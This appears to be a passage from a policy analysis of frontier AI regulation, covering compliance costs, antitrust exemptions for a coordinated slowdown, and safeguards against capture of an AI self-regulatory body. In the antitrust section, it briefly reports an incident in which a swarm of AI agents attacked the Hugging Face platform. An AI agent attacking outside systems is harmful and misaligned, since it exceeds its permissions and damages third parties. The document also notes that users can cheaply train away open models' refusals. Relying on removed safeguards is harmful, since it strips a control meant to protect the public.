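Websites chose which vendors to keep, and they seem to have preferred large ones when the legal risk rose, so small vendors did not lose customers simply because they could not afford to comply. A size threshold in an AI law would not prevent customers from making the same choice. A hospital that fears a lawsuit over an unsafe model may buy from a famous developer even if the law exempts a smaller one from testing.

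Evidence on new products is more worrying. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps may have depended on uses of personal data that the law was meant to stop, so the loss alone does not show that the law was bad.

### What frontier rules would cost

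Estimates of compliance costs for frontier AI are few and rough. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked several language models how many hours it would take to comply with New York's proposed frontier AI law. Their answers for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or $214,000 to $562,000 at $200 an hour. These are chatbot guesses about an early draft, but they are plausible for a law that mainly requires documents.

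Deep testing costs far more. Britain's AI testing institute, which examines models from several developers, has a budget of about $80 million a year. A developer that had to fund an institute of that size alone would spend 0.4 per cent of its revenue if it took in $20 billion a year, and 16 per cent if it took in $500 million. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. No law required the contract, and a rich company may buy much more than a regulator would demand. But if regulators came to treat such spending as normal practice, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would have to spend 40 per cent of it on evaluation.

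A frontier rule could thus cost half a million dollars or several hundred times as much, depending on whether it requires reports or thorough outside testing. Industry critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* add that audits could expose trade secrets, a potential loss that none of these figures includes.

Most of the proposals exempt small developers from the expensive duties. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a House draft with a revenue threshold that would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the newsletter article *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report on its models and on safety incidents. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework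 and undergo a yearly independent audit.

| Proposal | Developers that would face the main duties | What $20 million a year would mean for the smallest of them |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Those with a frontier model and at least $500 million in annual revenue | 4 per cent of revenue |
| Anthropic's framework | Those that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | 4 per cent of revenue, or 2 per cent of research spending |
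| FRONTIER Act, audit tier | Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | 40 per cent of revenue, or 6 per cent of a year's development spending |

The FRONTIER Act's audit tier could include the $50 million developer in the first example, but that developer would also be spending more than $300 million a year on AI. For a startup funded by investors, spending is a better measure of what it can afford than revenue. On these numbers, the bills would not crush small startups. The developers most at risk are those just above a threshold, which would have the same duties as companies forty times their size.

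### Training costs, and rivals who avoid them

Some experts think compliance costs do little to shut out rivals, because training a frontier model already costs so much more than testing one. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A $20 million test would not deter a company that can raise that much.

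The test adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller training run. Training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, so the test would add 14 per cent. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the company's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But the final training run is only part of the cost of a model, and the leading developers also spend billions on research, staff and failed experiments, so the test is still small relative to their total costs.

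For developers that follow the frontier cheaply, a safety test could cost more than the final training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. A $20 million test would have cost more than three times as much. A law that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would have exempted V3, which used about a thirtieth of that. But if lawmakers later lowered the threshold because capable models need less computing power than they used to, the law would cover such developers.

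Some duties would be a problem for open-weight developers however much they spent on compliance. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A law that required developers to monitor use or withdraw a dangerous model would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of covered models. AI Central, an unsigned newsletter, makes a milder argument about the White House Accord. The leading companies already had most of the Accord's controls, but AI Central argues that open-weight and mid-sized developers would have to build them from scratch if Congress made the Accord law.

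The safety case against open weights rests on the same facts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that a developer's monitors do not constrain a downloaded model, and that users can cheaply train away its refusals. A rule against releasing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon might therefore both prevent a real danger and remove the large developers' cheapest competitors. That loss of competition may be justified for the most dangerous models, but it is much harder to justify for a model that adds little to what anyone can already download.

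### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He was worried about AI beginning to speed up its own development and about an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, such limits could apply to computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Altman and Musk supported the call the same day.

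The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bare agreements to produce less, without this weighing. A pact to develop AI more slowly could be one of these.

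A safety motive may not protect an agreement among AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who agree to slow down because their race is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

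Amodei therefore wanted the government to issue what he called a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded within days. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an antitrust exemption, and that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic.

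Former Biden administration enforcers agreed that no exemption was necessary. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, who thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the division, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern.

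The developers did not all want the same thing. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it needed no antitrust waiver for the safety talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a general slowdown. However, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

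### Sharing a threat and agreeing on a date

Much of the disagreement disappears once sharing information about threats is separated from agreeing to limit competition. If one developer tells another that a group of accounts is trying to copy its model, both can block the accounts and keep competing. If they agree that neither will release a new model before March, they have stopped competing over something their customers care about. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. According to the Mondaq analysis, this is a useful model for AI threats but probably doesn't cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

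Just Security makes the best case that even the easier kind needs a new law. It is not a neutral source, because the people who wrote it had drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors of the current bill. It argues that company lawyers are cautious, that official opinions can take months, and that agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models.

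A lawsuit soon supported their point about private plaintiffs. Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of agreeing to slow AI, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public support for a slowdown does not prove an agreement, since each company may slow down on its own, but a cautious lawyer would still take the lawsuit into account.

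In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption. In its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of them oppose one, and many want guidance from the agencies. One expert points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July that covers both kinds of cooperation. A summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), puts China's theft of American models first and lists Google among the supporters. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

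The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and assistance on serious AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training or release of models, if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose.

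That is a demanding test, but the clause on delays has gaps. The companies must give notice, but they need not get approval or wait for a reply, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. The explicit ban on price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to the clause on sharing information. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, so a smaller developer might not learn that its competitors had made an agreement affecting it.

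The bill also gives more weight to the companies' purpose than to their agreement's effects, even though motives are hard for courts to infer. If the companies proved that they had acted only for safety, the government could stop them only by showing that their agreement was likely to increase AI risks overall. It could not object that the agreement did great damage to competition for a tiny gain in safety.

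### Who gains from a slower pace

A voluntary slowdown could help the leaders' rivals. The Forum's head put the American lead over foreign models at four to six months. If the leaders delayed their next models by two months and nobody else did, they would lose between a third and half of that lead. Ferguson's objection to combining an exemption with regulation is therefore stronger than an objection to either alone, because an exemption lets the leaders slow down together and regulation can stop everyone else from catching up while they do. Amodei wants regulation that covers every American frontier company, but the reason could be that a partial slowdown would not work.

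The leaders could also profit without shutting anybody out. Suppose each of them spends $2 billion on every new model. Replacing it every four months costs $6 billion a year, while replacing it every six months costs $4 billion. No company would dare to slow down alone, but if they all did, each would save $2 billion a year and sell its existing model for longer. Customers would wait longer for better models but would get whatever safety improvements the companies made with the extra time.

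Share prices offer a weak test of these theories. AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei's essay, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If investors had expected a profitable cartel, its members' shares should have risen. But many of the companies whose shares fell sell chips and other equipment to the developers, so they would lose from a slowdown even if the developers gained. Investors may also have been reacting to the warning itself.

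### Telling a safety rule from a barrier

A subsidy could help distinguish sincere developers from self-interested ones. Suppose the government offered to pay for the $20 million test for every developer with less than $500 million in revenue. Their models would still have to go through the same test, so safety wouldn't suffer, but the cost would no longer keep small developers out. A developer that cared only about safety would have little reason to oppose the offer. If a developer supported the test but lobbied against the subsidy, that would be good evidence that it wanted the barrier.

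Once a rule is in force, researchers could compare models that are equally dangerous. Let d be a model's danger as measured by someone other than its developer or the approving body. A rule that responds only to danger should satisfy

P(approval | d, large developer) = P(approval | d, small developer),

and the time to approval should be similar too. If small developers' models failed more often or waited longer at the same level of danger, something else would be holding them back. Passing this comparison is not enough, because a useless test can treat everybody equally. There should also be cases in which a large developer changed or withheld a model because of a result. If the large developers never had to change anything and the small ones kept leaving the market, the rule would be an entry barrier whatever its sponsors had intended.

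The most useful evidence about an agreement to slow down would be how it ends. If companies delay a model until a particular safeguard works and then release it, their behavior is consistent with their safety argument. If the delay continued after the safeguard worked, or spread to products that never posed the risk, it would look like an ordinary agreement to restrict output. Outsiders could check this only if they knew what the companies had promised at the start, and under the Banks–Schiff bill the notice recording those promises would be secret.

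## Safeguards against capture, and the evidence for each

In July 2026 Thomas published a detailed design for a supervised AI SRO. The supervising agency would decide which firms belong, independent governors would hold a board majority, and a levy on computing power would fund the body. Nobody has tried these safeguards on an AI body, so the evidence for them has to come from other industries and from simple arithmetic.

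### The membership boundary

Under Thomas's design, the SRO could advise on who counts as a frontier developer, but the agency would decide. The agency would update the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and eventually replace it with a test of capability. It could also designate individual companies that had plainly arranged their business to avoid the rules. Giving these decisions to the agency would take away incumbents' most direct means of keeping a rival out, and it would cause little delay because the boundary needs changing only occasionally. The agency would still depend on the SRO's members to explain what a capable model looks like.

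This safeguard also gives the White House more power. Thomas writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. An agency that can designate companies one at a time could use that power against a developer the president dislikes. Published criteria and a right to appeal in court would reduce this risk.

Companies that deploy open-weight models would have no vote in the SRO, but they would answer to the agency instead of a body run by their closed-model competitors. Thomas suggests that the agency keep a register of approved open-weight models and test them at public expense, sparing small developers a cost that might shut them out. The models would still have to meet domestic requirements, which the SRO's members would help write.

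Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Thomas argues that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He compares foreign developers to foreign companies that list shares in New York under rules they did not write. But people abroad can't opt out of a disease designed with an American model the way a company can list its shares elsewhere. The exclusion also removes British, Canadian and French developers that might have checked the leading American developers. A foreign company could try to get around the exclusion by buying an American one.

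Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. They expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to distrust an American body funded by industry. If the European Union, Britain, South Korea and Japan each received a seat, their governments would represent less than a tenth of humanity. Those seats would still be better than none, since people in those countries probably share interests with people in Lagos or Dhaka when the risk is a global disaster.

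### The arithmetic of the board

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and cites FINRA's 12-to-10 split as a model. FINRA reaches 12 only by counting its chief executive with the public governors. On a board of 22, a motion needs 12 votes. If the industry governors vote together, they need two independent votes to pass a rule but only one to block it, because a tie defeats the motion. The independents can pass a rule by themselves only if all 12 agree.

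Suppose each independent governor sides with the industry on a given question with probability p, and that they decide separately. The chance that the industry wins at least two of them is

1 − (1 − p)¹² − 12p(1 − p)¹¹,

which comes to 34 per cent when p is one in ten. With 14 independent and 8 industry governors, the industry would need four independent votes, and its chance would fall to 4 per cent. Real governors influence one another, so the difference would probably be smaller, but a margin of two seats looks thin. Nguyen and colleagues add that public governors can acquire new conflicts of interest over time, which they call "composition drift". A larger independent majority would leave fewer people on the board with recent industry experience. That seems an acceptable loss, because in Thomas's design the staff draft the rules and the board only approves them.

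The appointment rule is a more serious weakness. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the sitting independents and at least six of the ten industry governors, so five industry governors could block any candidate.

If those five kept blocking, the independents would lose their majority. Thomas wants staggered terms of more than four years. With six-year terms, two of the 12 independents would leave each year. If nobody replaced them, the board would be tied at 10 to 10 after one year, and the industry would have a majority of 10 to 8 after two. Industry governors' terms would end as well, but the members could elect their successors without the independents' approval. Long vacancies are a realistic worry, because Allensworth often found public seats empty on state licensing boards. The supervisor could cause vacancies too, because Thomas would give it a veto over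 candidates.

Thomas defends joint approval as a way to find independent governors whom the industry respects. It would also keep out candidates whom the industry has good reason to think incompetent. But the industry already elects ten governors of its own, and gaining its respect doesn't seem to justify giving it a veto over the other 12. If the veto stays, the law could keep outgoing governors in office until somebody replaces them. Limiting governors to one term would also remove their reason to court the industry's votes for reappointment.

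Elections for the industry seats should make it harder for one company to push a rule that helps only itself. Thomas's April design gave every member its own seat. The July design replaces this with elections, but how much that helps depends on the voting method. If 12 developers fill ten seats and each has one vote per seat, seven allied developers can choose all ten governors. If they instead fill three seats by proportional voting, any four developers can guarantee themselves one. Thomas would give each founder a seat at first and begin elections once membership passed a number set in law. If few new companies reach the frontier, elections might never begin.

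There is only weak evidence that independent board majorities change decisions. The NASD gained an independent majority in the 1990s along with several other reforms, so the effect of the majority is hard to isolate, and critics still accuse its successor, FINRA, of lenient enforcement.

### Money, staff and the power to change a test

The levy on computing power should stop a developer from threatening to withhold its dues. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $200 billion of computing sales would raise $200 million, two and a half times the budget of Britain's AI testing institute. Some developers, including Meta and xAI, run large data centres of their own and would contribute too little unless the law also counted computing that a company supplies to itself. Foreign customers who rent American computing power would also pay the levy but would have no say in how the body spent it.

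Nguyen and colleagues would go further, using only money from outside the industry to pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while the companies pay for shared testing equipment. The companies would also have to commit their money and access to their models together, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This protects rule-writing better than the levy does, but neutral money is scarce. Taxpayers' money depends on Congress, and private donors may have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is a prominent funder of AI safety work who also led an early investment in Anthropic.

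Lending company staff to the committees that draft rules brings in expertise but makes capture easier. Thomas would limit this risk by having permanent staff report to the board and by separating the people who design the tests from those who enforce them. The body could also cap the number of people from any one company and publish every draft. Both measures would slow the work somewhat.

Thomas proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee with direct access to the board. Officers who sign off on a model's tests might need a licence from the SRO, which they could take to another employer. The licence would give them a professional reason to refuse an improper order. But many of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA reported undue pressure, and an AI safety officer who quits has only a few other developers to work for.

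If the SRO failed to write a needed rule, the supervisor could order it to propose one by a deadline, then impose its own if the response was inadequate. FERC and the SEC each hold one of these powers, and the supervisor would hold both. This safeguard works only if the supervisor uses it, and FERC waited years to require winter protection for power plants.

Neither of Thomas's designs adequately protects the benchmarks. His April design would let changes to them take effect immediately. In July he wrote that the supervisor must approve every new rule, but he did not specify whether a benchmark counts as a rule. A better arrangement would let a stricter test take effect immediately but require public comment and the supervisor's approval for a looser one. The drawback is that a faulty test could delay a harmless model for months while the body corrected the test.

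### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on any of these safeguards concerns who chooses and pays the tester. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, and some auditors were evidently inventing their figures.

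The trial covered 473 plants and changed the rules for a random half of them in four ways:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

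Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that share by roughly 80 per cent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, in which the plant could no longer choose or pay them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

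The plants also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When plants exceeded a limit tenfold, the regulator usually threatened to close them or ordered their electricity cut off, but it rarely did either for small violations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also influenced the average. Limiting the weight of the most extreme readings cut the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

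The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecking. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might have begun to collude with the people checking them if it had run longer. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

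#### How far the result applies to AI

Under the White House Accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. An AI body could copy Gujarat's reform by paying evaluators from the computing levy and assigning them at random. This would protect the power to test and stop developers from trying one verifier after another. Evaluators would need time to learn an unfamiliar company's systems, so it would make sense to assign each one for two or three years instead of for a single model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

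The body could recheck every frontier model because there are so few. If three developers each released four models in a year and a second evaluation cost $5 million per model, rechecking them all would cost $60 million.

The largest difference is in what the testers measure. Engineers who sample the same pipe a few days apart should get similar results, but two skilled teams can honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because one may have found a better way to draw out the ability. A bonus for matching a second team's result would therefore reward conformity. It would be safer to pay evaluators more for finding dangers that others confirm, and to penalise them for missing dangers that an ordinary effort would have found.

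Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, many more than the groups that can now evaluate a frontier model. With four or five evaluators, random assignment still prevents developers from shopping for a lenient one, but the staff of each will know the others and may be reluctant to contradict them. While a factory cannot easily hide its chimney from an auditor, developers could limit what any evaluator sees, as OpenAI did with its embedded assessors.

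Honest reports reduced pollution where the plants expected serious penalties, and this may be the most important lesson. An AI body that assigned its evaluators perfectly but could not delay a release might get more accurate reports without getting safer models.

### Giving the public a voice

A public-interest group could act for people who cannot organise themselves. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) propose giving such a group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with firms, and the same right to bring a case. They argue that common remedies for capture, such as rotating officials and limiting their discretion, also prevent useful cooperation between regulators and firms. A third party could let that cooperation continue while watching for corruption. John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* makes a stronger claim, that money will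 capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part.

Ayres and Braithwaite admit that their case is purely theoretical. Somebody must also choose the group, and without safeguards a developer could fund a friendly one or lobby for its selection. They discuss letting political parties name the groups they would favour in their election platforms, or giving every citizen a voucher to fund a group. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite take the many subtle influences of interest groups too lightly, and doubts that their proposals would serve the general welfare. A law review article, *Empowering Stakeholders*, concludes that this kind of collaboration needs, at a minimum, local issues and groups willing to cooperate. Frontier AI is not a local issue, and its interest groups often distrust one another.

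In the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer groups could staff only about 50 standards committees at a time. It declined some other invitations but asked for drafts and minutes, so the standards body knew it might object later. At an AI body, a right to see drafts early could take less staff time than a seat and achieve much of the same effect, since one public seat on a board of 23 would rarely decide a vote. Foreign groups could use that right too.

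#### Paying for representation

American insurance regulation includes attempts to fund representation for the public. In *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz distinguishes two approaches. In one, a government office argues for consumers in official proceedings, as many states arranged for utility rates in the 1970s and 1980s. In the other, the regulator gives private consumer groups seats on advisory panels or reimburses their costs.

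The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) took the second approach. Schwarcz's *Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?* (2018) describes it as a private non-profit corporation whose manuals have the force of law because state insurance codes refer to them. In 2009 the NAIC's budget for consumer participation was $120,000, which the consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum called less than one industry lobbyist's salary. PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned By Insurers* (2009) reports that the NAIC had a handful of consumer representatives, most of them volunteers. Schwarcz, who was one of them, said most had other jobs and could do little between meetings. Both men wanted more support for their own side, but the budget figure is consistent with their complaints.

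One per cent of a $200 million levy would give public representatives at an AI body $2 million a year, almost 17 times what the NAIC spent. At the salaries Thomas expects, that would pay for two good engineers, who could check a few important benchmarks but not follow everything the body did.

California instead ties payment to results. Since 1988, a group that makes a substantial contribution to a hearing on insurance rates has been able to recover its costs from the insurer. Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the law, has collected most of the money. An AI body could similarly reward any group, foreign or domestic, that found a serious flaw in a proposed test. Companies would probably dispute which flaws are serious, and the hearings would slow the body down.

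#### Citizens' panels

A panel of ordinary people chosen by lot avoids the problem of deciding which organisation speaks for the public. Its members hear from experts for several weekends and then make recommendations. They could judge how much risk is worth accepting for faster progress, because that is not a technical question, though they could not design a test for biological weapons.

Citizens' panels usually lack the power to enforce their recommendations. In 2019 France convened 150 citizens to propose climate policies, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on nearly all of their 149 proposals unfiltered. The government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of them. An AI body could ignore a panel just as easily unless the law required it to respond publicly to each recommendation. Whoever chose the panel's question and experts could also influence what it recommended.

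Panels can include people from many countries. The Global Assembly, held for the 2021 climate summit, used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 participants from around the world. It had no authority over the negotiators. Even so, a similar panel could tell an American supervisor what people abroad think, which the supervisor would rarely learn through domestic procedures.

### Whistleblowers and publication

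Employees may know about problems that evaluators are not shown and therefore cannot report. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied frauds at large US companies. When someone other than management exposed the fraud, it was an employee in 17 per cent of cases, an auditor in about 10 per cent and the SEC in 7 per cent. Employees exposed 41 per cent of these frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can claim part of any money the government recovers, and 14 per cent elsewhere. Rewards probably explain some of that gap, though industries differ in other ways too.

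Thomas's April design calls for strong whistleblower protection, and he notes that FINRA created a whistleblower office after the Bernie Madoff fraud. California's 2025 AI law protects safety employees who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It does not give the same protection to those who report to an outside evaluator such as METR. Protecting reports to evaluators that the supervising agency had approved would close this gap without letting employees send secrets to anyone they liked. Companies could still get round the law by telling fewer employees about a dangerous result.

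Publishing results can change behaviour even without new penalties. A 1996 US law required water suppliers to report on their water quality each year, and large suppliers to mail the report to customers. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that mailing the reports cut violations by 30 to 44 per cent. However, customers care about their own tap water, and may care much less about a global risk that they do little to cause or prevent.

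Publication also helps people abroad more directly than most other safeguards, since anyone can read a public report. But details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues would publish ratings, keep other findings between the evaluator and the developer, and classify the details of dangerous capabilities. They want the body to define these categories before its first classified finding, because officials tend to expand secrecy when nobody has set its limits. A developer could still ask for secrecy to hide an embarrassing failure, so somebody without a stake in the result should decide each request.

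### One regulator or several

All of these safeguards could apply to a single SRO. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) instead proposes that several private regulators compete. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license regulators that could achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate the industry.

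Hadfield and Clark's main example concerns biological weapons. A government would appoint a group of experts to license companies that test models for dangerous abilities. To keep its licence, a company would have to show that its tests justified high confidence that a model did not help terrorists make certain toxins. The testing companies would compete on price and convenience, while the licence requirements kept their standards from slipping. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in better testing methods, which they think government agencies are bad at inventing.

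Hadfield and Clark accept that competition between regulators might not work where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Each regulator needs several clients and must be able to lose some of them to a competitor. With five frontier developers, three regulators could not have even two clients each. Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government can supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. That advantage disappears at the frontier, where there may be as many regulators as developers.

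Governments also cannot judge regulators by outcomes for every risk. A government can count accidents involving self-driving cars and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many, but it cannot count the plagues created with AI's help that a regulator prevents. For such risks, the experts would have to rely on tests, so whoever influenced the tests could still weaken the system.

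Thomas objects that the experts would have to run their own tests to check the regulators' results, which would duplicate the work. The Gujarat trial suggests that some duplication is worthwhile, since the only arrangement there that produced mostly honest reports included repeated readings. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, recommends rewarding private regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This also requires checks, because the government has to find out what the regulators missed.

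The trial is stronger evidence against letting developers choose their regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk, citing the credit-rating agencies before 2008 as a warning. A compromise would be to license several regulators, assign them to developers, and give more assignments to those whose findings held up best when rechecked. This would remove the regulators' reason to please developers while preserving their incentive to invent better tests.

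Regulatory markets, unlike a single American SRO, would let each country license only the regulators it trusted, and a developer would have to use one of them to sell there. Hadfield and Clark describe an imaginary market with seven regulators of facial recognition, in which Canada accepts all seven while Japan and the United Arab Emirates each reject some. A poor country could copy a richer one's decisions and still change its mind later. But a licence, like any condition of sale, would do little against an attack that begins in another country.

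### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Power it protects | How firms could get round it | Cost in expertise or speed | Help for people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor sets the boundary | Membership | Lobby the supervisor, or train just below the threshold | Small | None by itself |
| No votes for foreign firms | Membership | Buy an American developer | Loses foreign expertise | Negative, unless others speak for them |
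| Independent majority | Board | Win over two governors, or block replacements | Less technical knowledge on the board | Only if some governors represent them |
| Elected industry seats | Board | Vote as a bloc | Small | None |
| Levy on computing | Funding | Lobby for a low rate, or use untaxed computing | Small | None, though foreign customers pay |
| Limits on lent staff | Rule-writing | Influence permanent staff informally | Slower drafting | None |
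| Comment period for looser tests | Rule-writing | Flood the process with technical comments | Slower correction of bad tests | Some, if foreigners can comment |
| Assigned and rechecked evaluators | Testing | Restrict access, or weaken the test itself | A second evaluation | Yes, for risks that cross borders |
| Funded public representatives | Rule-writing | Promote a friendly group | Longer hearings | Only if foreign groups qualify |
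| Citizens' panels | Rule-writing | Choose the question, then ignore the answer | Months for each question | Yes, if members come from many countries |
| Whistleblower protection | Testing | Tell fewer employees | Some risk of leaks | Yes, if the supervisor acts on reports |
| Publication duties | Testing and rule-writing | Claim that security requires secrecy | May help attackers | Yes |
| Competing regulators | Testing | Choose the most lenient | Duplicated work | Yes, where their country issues licences |

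Most of these safeguards can make an American supervisor follow its mandate more faithfully, but they cannot make it value foreign lives if the mandate leaves them out. Congress could require the supervisor to publish an estimate of the harm abroad whenever it approved a rule. In the five-developer example, the estimate would be $76.8 billion, 24 times the harm to Americans. The supervisor could still approve the weak rule, but it would have to publish that estimate.
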